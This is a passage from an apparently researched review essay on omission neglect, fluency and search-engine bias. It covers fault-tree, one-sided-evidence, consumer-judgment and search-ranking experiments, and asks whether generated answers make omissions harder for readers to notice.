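| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | pruned | 10.8 | pruned |
| Ignition | 14.4 | pruned | 24.8 | pruned |
| Mischief | 5.1 | pruned | 2.5 | pruned |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| "All other" with full allowance for the pruning | – | 46.8 | – | 44.1 |

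Students with the full tree assigned 39 percentage points to the pruned branches. Students with the pruned tree moved only about six of those points (16%) into "all other problems" and spread most of the rest over the branches they could see. The other pruned tree lacked the battery, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause. There, "all other problems" rose to 22.7%, when it should have reached 61.1%.

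Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with the students' 16% on the same tree. But the groups of mechanics were very small, and they still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

Most participants barely used the tree's branch for anything it left out, even though the instructions warned them that the main categories probably didn't cover everything. In a follow-up study, participants who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

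These results cast doubt on the idea that lists make omissions easy to notice. A fault tree is an itemised list, and people overlooked large omissions from it even though it included a branch labelled "all other problems", which a page of search results does not have.

There are several possible explanations, and some of them would make the participants look quite sensible. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three:

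- Availability: causes that the tree doesn't name are less likely to come to mind.
- Ambiguity: some causes could belong under more than one heading, so people may file a cause from a pruned branch under a branch that remains.
- Credibility: people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the major causes, and infer that anything left out must be rare.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was. In separate tasks, they measured availability by having people think up causes of a fault, and ambiguity by having people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it where the categories were unclear. Participants had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in "all other problems".

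This suggests that people overlook missing items mainly because they do not think of them, rather than because they assume an expert would have included anything important. The result may not fully apply to generated answers, where trust could matter more. Someone who asks a chatbot for ways to fix a lawn has more reason to expect the main options than someone looking at a diagram in an experiment.

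People also give things more weight when they are named separately. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe how people generally judge a possibility as more likely when its components are spelled out, and as less likely when the components of its alternatives are. By the same logic, readers would give clover much less weight if an answer ended with "other methods may also work" than if it named clover, even though the vague phrase includes it.

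### When people know they have heard one side

A missing cause resembles an entity omission, while a viewpoint omission is closer to a legal dispute in which only one party has spoken. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) examines what people do when they know they have heard only one side.

One case concerned David Thornton, a union representative who was visiting staff at a drugstore. The manager told him to meet staff in a back room during their breaks. When Thornton refused, the police arrested him for trespassing, and he sued the company for false arrest. Every participant read this background. Some then read only Thornton's argument, that the store had let him talk to staff on the shop floor for three years and was using the arrest to intimidate him. Others read only the company's reply, that the union contract allowed the manager's demand.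 A "jury" of other students read both arguments and voted individually.

The participants' main task was to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The experimenters told them repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had seen both sides. The experimenters also made the missing arguments easy to guess, since neither side used facts that weren't in the background summary.

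Predictions still favored the side people had read. Across six cases, students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who saw only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Jurors, who had read everything, predicted 11.3. The 2.8-vote gap is modest, but it grew to 4.9 when 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video.

Students given only one side were also slightly more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked for a range that had a 90% chance of containing the true number of votes. People who know less should give wider ranges, but in the written version the range averaged 10.4 votes for students given one side and 11.1 for those given both. The video version produced a similar difference. People given one side were no more accurate overall, and those who read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate than the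 jurors.

Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together. One party's case is coherent, but hearing the reply introduces conflict. If they are right, a generated answer that omits opposing arguments could leave readers more confident than one that includes them. The experiment did not vary how easy the arguments were to read, so it can't show whether fluent writing strengthens the effect.

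The bias was largest when both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments, and small when the jury was nearly unanimous. Omitting one side may therefore do little harm when that side is weak, but it is likely to matter much more when reasonable people are evenly split.

In a final experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the participants, before they made their predictions, whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, participants expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker. They seem to have already had a reasonable view of the other side, but not to have used it until they were asked.

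These participants knew what kind of information was missing but failed to correct for it. A label such as "this answer presents one side" may therefore help less than it appears to, because readers can accept the label and still base their judgment on the side they were shown.

### The feeling of knowing enough

Users of generated answers rarely get a clear warning that information is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave people half of the relevant information without telling them so and asked whether they had enough. The illusion is the assumption that the information one has is enough to understand a situation.

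In one study, 1,261 people in the United States, recruited online, read an article about a school whose local water supply was drying up and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping the two separate. For 252 people, the article contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate.

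People who read half the arguments rated their information as highly as people who read all of them. The estimated difference on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.02. They also felt just as competent to decide, but their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read. About 55% of those who read all the arguments favoured merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the case for it and 23% of those who read only the case against.

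The half-informed groups were also more confident in their recommendation (71 points out of 100, compared with 65). When some of them later read the missing arguments, their confidence fell from 71 to 67. This matches what Brenner and colleagues found, although here people didn't know they had seen only one side.

In every group that answered the question, participants said they still had some questions about the school, with average scores near the middle of the scale. But those with half the information scored about the same as those with all of it. Participants had some general suspicion, but it was unrelated to whether anything was missing, as one would expect if d′ were close to zero.

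However, the main rating is imprecise because it combines how sufficient, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy people found the information, and half an article can be just as believable as a whole one. A separate question, about whether people understood enough key details to decide, is more relevant. Average scores on it were again similar across the groups, at around two-thirds of the maximum.

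Gehlbach and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own study, which is that the result may seem trivial because participants had no way of knowing what the experimenters had withheld. They reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. The objection is also slightly overstated, because an article with three arguments for merging two schools and none against it gives an attentive reader some reason to suspect an omission.

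Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to stick with their first view after reading the missing arguments, and most did. But enough switched that the groups' recommendations ended up about the same as those of people who had read everything at once. The school was fictional and few participants can have had strong feelings about it, so opinions on familiar political disputes may be harder to change.

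### Expertise and criteria

Omission neglect is weaker under some conditions. Much of the evidence comes from consumer research. In an early study, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) asked people to judge a camera after reading either a few good points about it or many. People with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about as favourably and confidently in both cases. Experts were less likely to form an extreme opinion from the short description.

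In a later paper, *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) looked for the reason. They suspected that people without firm criteria infer from the description which features matter. In their first experiment, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and paint, while others read about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the text away and asked which features are most important when judging any bicycle.

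On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other students had read about. Those who knew least about bicycles showed the largest difference, 2.31 against 1.00. The experts averaged 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

There were only 18 experts, though, and their apparent resistance came mainly from those who had read unfavourable comments. Experts who had read favourable ones listed an average of 2.38 mentioned features and 1.25 unmentioned ones, much like everybody else. With so few people in each group, these figures could mean very little. Together with the camera and fault-tree results, they suggest that expertise helps somewhat. But people often lack expertise when they search, since they tend to look up things they don't already know.

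Having a list of criteria is a partial substitute for expertise. In another of the 2003 experiments, 98 business students read a description of three good features of a car. They then divided 100 percentage points among the features that matter in a car, including a category for "all other attributes". Half had a complete list of nine features, and the other half had a list of only the three in the description.

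The three mentioned features received 34.7% of the weight with the complete list and 80.8% with the pruned list. Students with the pruned list also rated the car higher, at 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.31 for those with the complete list. They felt they had somewhat better information too, although the description was equally short for everyone.

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues recommend choosing criteria before looking at the evidence. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because students saw the list of criteria after reading about the car and before rating it. The researchers also supplied the criteria, and in doing so told students which features the description had left out. Someone drawing up their own criteria for weed control may forget clover at that stage too.

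The extra question that Brenner and colleagues asked is more encouraging, because it removed more than half of the bias without revealing any of the missing arguments. It did tell people which side to think about, which is easy when a dispute has two known parties. An equivalent question about clover would have to mention that there may be another kind of remedy.

Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) report in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* that people are also more sensitive to missing information when they think in concrete rather than abstract terms. A good mood had a similar effect in the 2022 experiments, but searchers cannot count on being in either state of mind.

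### One car or two

Having another object for comparison is the condition most relevant to search. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 83 students read a transcript of an invented radio programme about cars. It gave the price of a compact car, Brand A, and three of its good points, such as quick acceleration or a strong repair record. Forty-six students read only about Brand A, while the other 37 also read about Brand B, which had a similar price and six good points that the programme had not mentioned for Brand A.

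The students again listed the features that matter most in a car. Brand A's description included three features and left out six, so the researchers halved the count for the missing features to make the two counts comparable. Students who saw Brand A alone scored 1.53 for the features in its description and 0.88 for the others. Students who saw it alongside Brand B scored 1.30 and 1.31, so the mentioned features no longer had an advantage.

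Brand A's rating also fell, from 1.29 to 0.66 on the scale from −4 to +4. A statistical analysis suggested that it fell because students gave less weight to the three features they knew about. The students with two cars were also slightly less confident and slightly less satisfied with the information about Brand A, but those differences could have been due to chance.

A result list resembles the two-car condition, and this resemblance is the best psychological argument for expecting lists to reveal more omissions. Ten pages by different authors will usually cover somewhat different topics. If one extract mentions the cost of a treatment, a reader may realise that the others don't. A single generated answer is more like Brand A on its own, because the reader has nothing beside it to show which topics are missing.

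However, this inference comes from judgments about cars, not a test of search. Brand B's description helped because it contained exactly the features that Brand A's lacked, and the researchers gave both descriptions to every student in that group. Searchers may open only one page, or several that copy one another and so omit the same information.

A simpler explanation for Brand A's lower rating is that it may have looked worse next to Brand B, which had twice as many good points and which students liked better. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this contrast could have played a part. It would not explain why the students' lists of important features changed, but those lists don't directly show whether students noticed the missing information, and nobody asked them what the description of Brand A had left out.

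The experiment also concerned missing facts about a product that everyone could see. An entity omission removes the product itself, so it is more like a pruned branch of the fault tree, where an itemised format gave little protection. A generated answer can also make its own comparisons, such as herbicide against hand-weeding. If it gives the cost of only one, a reader might well ask about the other and still not think of clover, a third option that the answer left out.

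## Whether fluent writing makes an answer seem complete

Omission neglect can occur without good prose, as it did when the students looking at a diagram overlooked half the causes of a car fault. The third premise is that fluent writing makes people overlook even more, because an answer that reads easily feels complete.

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. In a text, it depends on how quickly readers can make out the letters and follow the words and sentences. Generated answers tend to be easy to read in both respects, but they also have other features that could make them seem complete.

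### Seven features that usually come together

Take this short answer to the question about weedy lawns:

"Pull up weeds after rain, when the roots come out easily. Then mow high, so that the grass shades out new seedlings. Treat whatever survives with a selective weedkiller."

Each row of the table changes mainly one feature of it. Clover is missing from every version.

| Feature | Changed version |
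|---|---|
| Fluency | "Manual weed extraction, root detachment being easier following precipitation, should precede elevated mowing, seedling suppression by shade being the object, and selective herbicide application to survivors." |
| Coherence | "Mow high. A selective weedkiller is an option. Weeds come out easily after rain." |
| Brevity | The original, plus two sentences on sharpening the mower blades |
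| Confident wording | "Pulling up weeds after rain might help. Mowing high could shade out some seedlings, and a selective weedkiller may deal with the rest." |
| Single voice | "One gardener pulls up weeds after rain. Another just mows high. A third swears by selective weedkiller." |
| Visible citations | The original, with a link to a gardening site after each sentence |
| AI label | The original, under the words "AI-generated" instead of a columnist's name |

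These changes don't isolate each feature perfectly, since a longer text takes more effort to read and "might help" is a weaker claim than "helps". But moving from a result list to a generated answer changes nearly all seven features at once. A list contains fragments by several authors, each with its own link, and they aren't arranged as an argument. If people overlook more in the generated answer, fluency is only one of the possible reasons.

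Some readers don't notice the AI label. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which about a fifth of participants (387 of 2,004) answered incorrectly when asked whether their results page had included an AI summary.

Coherence is easy to confuse with completeness. A text is coherent if its parts fit together, and complete if nothing important is missing, so leaving something out can make a text more coherent. For example, many selective lawn weedkillers also kill clover, so an answer that recommended both would have to explain the conflict. If the answer leaves out clover, the three remedies fit together neatly. Brenner and colleagues give the same explanation for the confidence of readers who saw only one side.

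### How ease could stop people looking

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The reader finds the answer easy to read.
2. The reader takes that ease as a sign that the answer is true, or that they now understand the subject.
3. The parts of the answer fit together, so nothing in it raises a question.
4. The reader feels ready to decide and never starts looking for gaps.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, note that fluency can be a legitimate sign of truth when it goes together with valid cues. It is a poor guide to truth when it comes from something irrelevant, such as a clear typeface.

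This account has a gap between judging an answer true and judging it complete. Someone can believe every sentence about pulling, mowing and spraying and still wonder whether there is another method. Most experiments on fluency ask people whether a statement is true or how much they have learned, so they provide evidence about the second step but little about the fourth step.

### Reading ease and judged truth

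In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 students judged whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white background, some in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read.

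Students judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones at chance level. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen clear statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen faint one about 54% of the time.

Even this small effect may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied colour contrast in two online experiments. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they didn't judge those statements to be truer. A sudden switch from faint to clear text made no difference either. After combining their data with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

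Text colour is also a poor stand-in for good prose, because AI Overviews and ordinary web pages both use legible type. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) varied wording instead. In English, "more than" is more common before large numbers and "less than" before small ones. People processed these common combinations faster and more accurately, and were more likely to judge claims containing them true, although Zhang and Schwarz caution that the truth result may have another explanation. If ease of processing does explain it, the result is more relevant to language models than findings about coloured text are, because models tend to produce common sequences of words.

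By far the largest body of evidence concerns repetition. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, and the leading explanation is that repetition makes it easier to process. Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. By the same rough conversion, people would rate a repeated statement as truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

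The tendency to believe repeated statements is well established, but it isn't clear that fluency causes it. A rival theory is that repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory, and that people judge truth by how well those links fit together. The effect also depends on repetition, which someone who reads a generated answer once hasn't had.

### Fluent lectures and overestimated learning

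Lecture experiments come closer to measuring a sense of completeness, because they ask students how much they think they have learned. Researchers typically deliver the same material smoothly or haltingly, then compare students' estimates with their test results. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, students think they learn more from a teacher who stands upright and makes eye contact, even when they learn no more.

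Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, studied instructor fluency using a 22-minute lecture, long enough to resemble part of a real class. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, again found that students were more confident they had learned from a fluent instructor but did not learn more.

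Deslauriers (2019) found a similar mismatch in large introductory university physics courses. Students were randomly assigned to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. This is weaker evidence about fluency, because an active class differs from a lecture in much more than how smoothly the instructor speaks.

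The experiments with polished lectures have a similar problem. A lecturer who speaks smoothly probably also seems confident and well organised, so the experiments vary several of the table's features together. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, from Improve with Metacognition, distinguishes clear presentation from clear print and casts doubt on whether laboratory effects of print carry over to real studying.

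Still, these experiments give the best support for the second step of the mechanism, in which people mistake an easy presentation for their own understanding. They give less support for the fourth step. In one early experiment, students who had watched the video could then study a script of it. If the polished delivery had made them feel they knew enough, they should have stopped sooner, but the delivery had no significant effect on how long they studied.

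The lectures also had the same content in both versions. An experiment on omission would have to drop a topic from the lecture and test whether students were less likely to notice it was missing when the lecturer spoke well.

### Hard-to-read fonts and careful thought

If easy reading keeps people from looking for gaps, harder reading might make them look. Alter and colleagues made this idea famous in 2007, when they gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball seems to cost ten cents but costs five. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45 of the three, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

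Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among 7,367 people, the average was 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the difficult font to 0.05 more, so a useful benefit is very unlikely. Only the original experiment had found a significant improvement.

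Meyer and colleagues also traced the whole original effect to one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font and four of 20 solved in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The 20 students with the normal font seem to have been unusually weak on that problem by chance.

People did spend slightly longer on the problems in the difficult font, 53 seconds against 50, but they may have needed the extra time just to decipher the letters. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit for non-maths problems either.

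One of the other tests more closely resembles noticing a flaw in a text. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although the Ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that a difficult font helped people avoid this mistake. Meyer and Frederick put the question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. In the normal font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% in the difficult font, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

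Song and Schwarz had warned people to look out for badly formed questions, while the crowd in Boston got no warning. A difficult font may therefore help only people who are already looking for a problem, and so do little for someone reading a generated answer without suspicion. The original result may also have been a fluke.

Some findings have replicated better. Meyer and colleagues think difficult fonts probably help memory, although the effect has not appeared in every replication. They also found that slightly fewer people bet on the favourite in American football when the question was hard to read (60.0% against 61.5%), but the difference disappeared when they reworded the question.

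These failures remove what had seemed the most direct evidence that ease of reading controls how carefully people think. They don't show that fluent prose is harmless, because a difficult font makes the letters harder to read without making the sentences less clear.

### Experiments with model-written text

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a generated answer seems more complete to people when it is easier to read but has the same content. In the closest one, researchers varied how confident the wording was and asked people about errors.

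Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one image with a short scenario and a language model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour shown was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had edited others to leave out a critical premise or step, contradict themselves, or invent a detail. They also changed words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

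| Explanation | People who reported an error | d′ against sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The d′ values follow from the percentages, with the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate. Omissions were clearly the hardest flaw to detect, but participants still detected some of them. Participants had an advantage over searchers because they could compare the explanation with the image and the scenario.

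People were less likely to report an error when the model's tone was confident than when it was neutral, though their agreement with its verdict and their trust in it stayed about the same. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. The confident tone lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by an estimated 0.49, which would reduce a 40% chance of flagging an omission to about 29%.

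However, this estimate combines sound and flawed explanations. If the same drop applies to the sound ones, false alarms fall from 15.5% to about 10%, and d′ barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.72. Confident wording may have made people less suspicious of all the explanations without making them much worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. Either way, fewer people would look for the missing step, which matters in everyday search but isn't the same as the omission being better hidden.

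Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, suggest that fluent answers make inaccurate information harder to spot. Their experiments can't test this, because they varied the answers' facts, sources and viewpoints but not their fluency.

Model-written text may not always persuade by being easy to read. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared a language model's arguments with those of people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Its language analysis suggests that the model was more persuasive because its writing was sophisticated and confident, although complexity alone didn't fully explain the advantage. Sophisticated writing can be harder to read, so readers may trust it because it sounds expert rather than because it is easy to read. The model became less persuasive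 over the course of the experiment, so its advantage may not last.

### One text or several

A simpler explanation than fluency is that people might overlook more in a generated answer because they are reading one text instead of several. If so, a clumsy summary would hide omissions just as well as a fluent one.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by presenting the same remedies in four forms: a fluent summary, a clumsy summary, a set of fluent extracts and a set of clumsy extracts. Half the participants in each group would get a version with clover and half a version without, so researchers could calculate d′. If fluency hides omissions, people should do worse with fluent text in both formats. If only the number of texts matters, people should do equally badly with both summaries and better with both sets of extracts.

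Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but the existing evidence favours the simpler explanation over fluency. In the two-car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, a second description made students give more weight to features missing from the first, even though the first was just as fluent as before.

Disagreement may matter more than the number of texts. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. One group read an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and another read arguments for and against it. DeepSeek V3 wrote both kinds, so they were probably about equally fluent.

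People accepted about 58% of the wrong answers when they saw only supporting arguments and 47% when they saw both sides. With no explanation, they accepted just over half. A single fluent text can therefore leave room for doubt if it includes the opposing case. But each group had only 25 people, and those who read the model's long, unedited reasoning were just as accurate overall as those who read both sides.

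Wang, Goyal and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether people feel they have enough information in *First Impressions* (2026). They showed 278 people an AI summary and a set of customer reviews for each of four Amazon products. They made summaries more negative or positive by changing the verdicts ("fast" to "slow", for instance) but kept the sentence structure, so the versions were about equally easy to read.

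When the summary and the reviews agreed, 89.3% of responses rated the information as sufficient. The share fell when they conflicted, but it was still 80.6%. The simpler explanation would predict this drop, which occurred even though fluency hardly varied.

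## How often people notice bias in ranked results

The fourth premise is that people notice a gap or a slant less often in a generated answer than in a ranked list. Testing it requires knowing how often people notice either one in a list. If they hardly ever do, the rate for generated answers can't be much lower.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the search engine manipulation effect, the shift in opinion that researchers can produce by ordering search results to favour one side. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson first described it in a 2015 paper covering five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper with testimony to the US Senate.

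### Thirty pages in a chosen order

For each of the first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 people around San Diego. The topic was Australia's 2010 election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans were unlikely to have views on it. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Participants read short biographies of both candidates, rated how much they liked and trusted each, and said which one they would vote for.
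2. They spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real results on five pages of six. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first and those that favoured Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.
3. They rated the candidates and voted again.
4. The computer asked whether anything about the search rankings had "bothered" them and gave them space to explain.

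Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, so only the order differed. To measure the effect, Epstein and Robertson counted how many people in the two biased groups chose the favoured candidate before the search (x) and after it (x′), and calculated

(x′ − x) / x.

In the first experiment, 31 of the 68 people in the biased groups chose the favoured candidate before searching and 46 did so afterwards, a rise of 48.4%. The 15 extra votes came from 22% of the people in those groups. Both figures are correct, but the research papers report the first, which sounds much larger.

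Participants counted as aware of the bias only if they ticked a box saying something had bothered them and then wrote a comment suggesting they had noticed the bias. In the first experiment, 25% did both.

### Hiding the slant with one link

In the other two San Diego experiments, Epstein and Robertson tried to make the bias harder to see by masking it, which means mixing a few opposing items into biased material. They swapped the results at ranks 4 and 27 in the second experiment, and those at ranks 3 and 28 in the third. Each swap left the first page with five results for the favoured candidate and one for the other. Awareness of the bias fell to 15% in the second experiment and to zero in the third.

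The fourth experiment used the stronger mask again, with 2,100 people recruited online across the United States. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 voters still undecided between three real candidates.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the procedure without a mask on three topics other than elections. The topics were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The data date from March 2016.

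| Experiment | Mask | People in biased groups | Rise in support for the favoured side | Extra supporters as a share of those people | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | None | 68 | 48.4% | 22% | 25% |
| San Diego 2 | Rank 4 | 68 | 63.3% | 28% | 15% |
| San Diego 3 | Rank 3 | 68 | 36.7% | 16% | 0% |
| US, online | Rank 3 | 1,400 | 37.1% | 19% | 8.6% |
| India, 2014 election | – | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% | 0.5% |
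| Artificial intelligence | None | 246 | 25.0% | 13% | 38.2% |
| Fracking | None | 286 | 30.9% | 15% | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | None | 252 | 17.8% | 10% | 28.6% |

When the first page of a list is plainly one-sided, between a quarter and a half of people notice and say so. The 2015 paper's conclusion that a simple mask can make bias "undetectable to virtually every user" suggests a much lower rate. Epstein and Li describe the rates for artificial intelligence and sexual orientation as typical of unmasked experiments, but all three of their rates are higher than the 25% found in San Diego.

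Masking seems to work, though less well than the small experiments suggest. The drop from 25% to 15% could be due to chance. Zero out of 68 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and 8.6% of the much larger online sample noticed the bias under the same mask. Epstein and Robertson suggest that the online participants were more used to the internet.

Just one opposing link among six was enough to keep more than 90% of people from reporting a slant. A generated answer that gives critics one sentence out of six might have the same effect, but these experiments can't show that.

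Familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to help people notice bias. Epstein and Li's participants rated their knowledge of the arguments about sexual orientation at 7.3 out of 10 and of those about fracking at around 4, yet they noticed the bias least often on sexual orientation. The Indian voters knew their candidates well, and only ten of 2,150 reported a slant. With so few topics, other differences between the pages could explain this. In the American online experiment, people who were more familiar with the candidates did shift their opinions less. Support rose by 19.3% among those who knew the candidates fairly well and by 38.7% among the rest.

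### Counting only the people who were bothered

Epstein and Robertson didn't ask participants directly about bias, because leading questions prompt people to report things they never noticed. They acknowledge that their vaguer question probably missed some people who had noticed the bias.

The undercount could be large. Someone might notice that every link on the page praises Gillard, conclude that Gillard is the better candidate, and so not be bothered by the results. Someone else might be bothered, but not enough to type an explanation when being paid one dollar to take part.

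On the other hand, the question directs attention to the rankings, which nothing does in an ordinary search. Some people may have recognised the slant only when they looked back, so the question isn't a pure measure of spontaneous noticing.

Neither paper's awareness rates include the control group, so they can't be used to calculate d′, a measure of how well people can tell a slanted list from a fair one. The missing control rate matters most when awareness rates are low. If 1% of people who saw a balanced order had also complained of bias, an awareness rate of 8.6% would give a d′ of about 0.96, which is moderate. If 5% had complained, d′ would be 0.28. Requiring people to describe the bias in their own words probably reduced false alarms, but by an unknown amount.

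### Noticing without resisting

In the online experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who recognised the bias and by 36.3% among the other 1,280. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a candidate's dominance of the list as confirmation that the candidate is better.

Later accounts state this finding more confidently than the evidence supports. *Search Engine Agendas*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that people who saw the bias were more likely to be influenced by it, and Epstein and Li also state that they shifted further. But the 95% confidence interval for the aware group runs from 32.4% to 57.6%, which easily includes the figure for everyone else. The difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance. The Indian experiment found a difference in the same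 direction, but only ten people in it noticed the bias, so it adds almost no evidence.

People also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Those who noticed the slant may have read more of the results than those who didn't, and so taken in more of the favoured candidate's case.

In these data, noticing the bias gave no obvious protection. Even the lower end of the interval, 32.4%, is a substantial shift. Of the four levels of noticing, these people had reached recognition but apparently not correction, much like the students who predicted jury votes after reading one side's arguments.

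### The distance from a real election

The largest numbers attached to this research are the least reliable. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig begins a critique of the 2015 paper with the claims that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more", and by as much as 80% in some groups. Epstein's group was still using this range in 2025, when *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* stated that biased results can shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

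The 80% figure is the percentage increase in support for the candidate among moderate Republicans, not the share of them who changed their minds. If half the group favoured the candidate to begin with, an 80% increase would mean that 40% of the group had moved. Moderate Republicans were also the most extreme of many overlapping subgroups in the online experiment.

The lower figure is also doubtful, at least for real elections. The only experiment on a live campaign found a rise of 10.6%, and the extra votes came from about 4% of participants. Epstein and Robertson raise this to 19.8% by excluding 56 people who had abandoned the favoured candidate, but excluding people who moved in the opposite direction would increase the measured effect in any experiment.

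They estimate what biased rankings could do to a two-person race by multiplying the share of voters with internet access, the share of those voters who are undecided, and the rise in support. With values of 80%, 10% and 25%, rankings could decide a race with a margin of up to two percentage points. With the 10.6% from India in place of 25%, that margin falls to about 0.8 points, which would still be enough to decide some elections, including the Australian one used in the experiments.

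The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of a single search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may fade, although they expect repeated exposure over a campaign to strengthen it. They deliberately slanted the rankings in their experiments. Epstein told Communications of the ACM that there was no evidence of any search company manipulating election results, and Google denied ever doing so.

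The artificial rankings probably matter more to whether people notice bias than the artificial vote does. Few real result pages would put six endorsements of the same candidate in a row. Real slant is likely to be patchier, more like that of the masked lists, so their noticing rates of zero to 15% may be a better guide to everyday search than the 25% to 50% for unmasked lists.

### Order or exposure

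Epstein's group has replicated the effect several times. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), which also tested warnings about bias, found a rise of 39.0%. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* found a rise of 44.1% among people who saw ordinary results without an answer box. Other groups have also found that search results affect opinions and decisions, but they disagree about why.

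Epstein and colleagues attribute the effect largely to order, with people giving more weight to whatever ranks higher. The alternative is that exposure drives the effect, with people clicking near the top of the list and adopting whichever view they read most about. Either explanation fits the original experiments, because the whole first page favoured one side.

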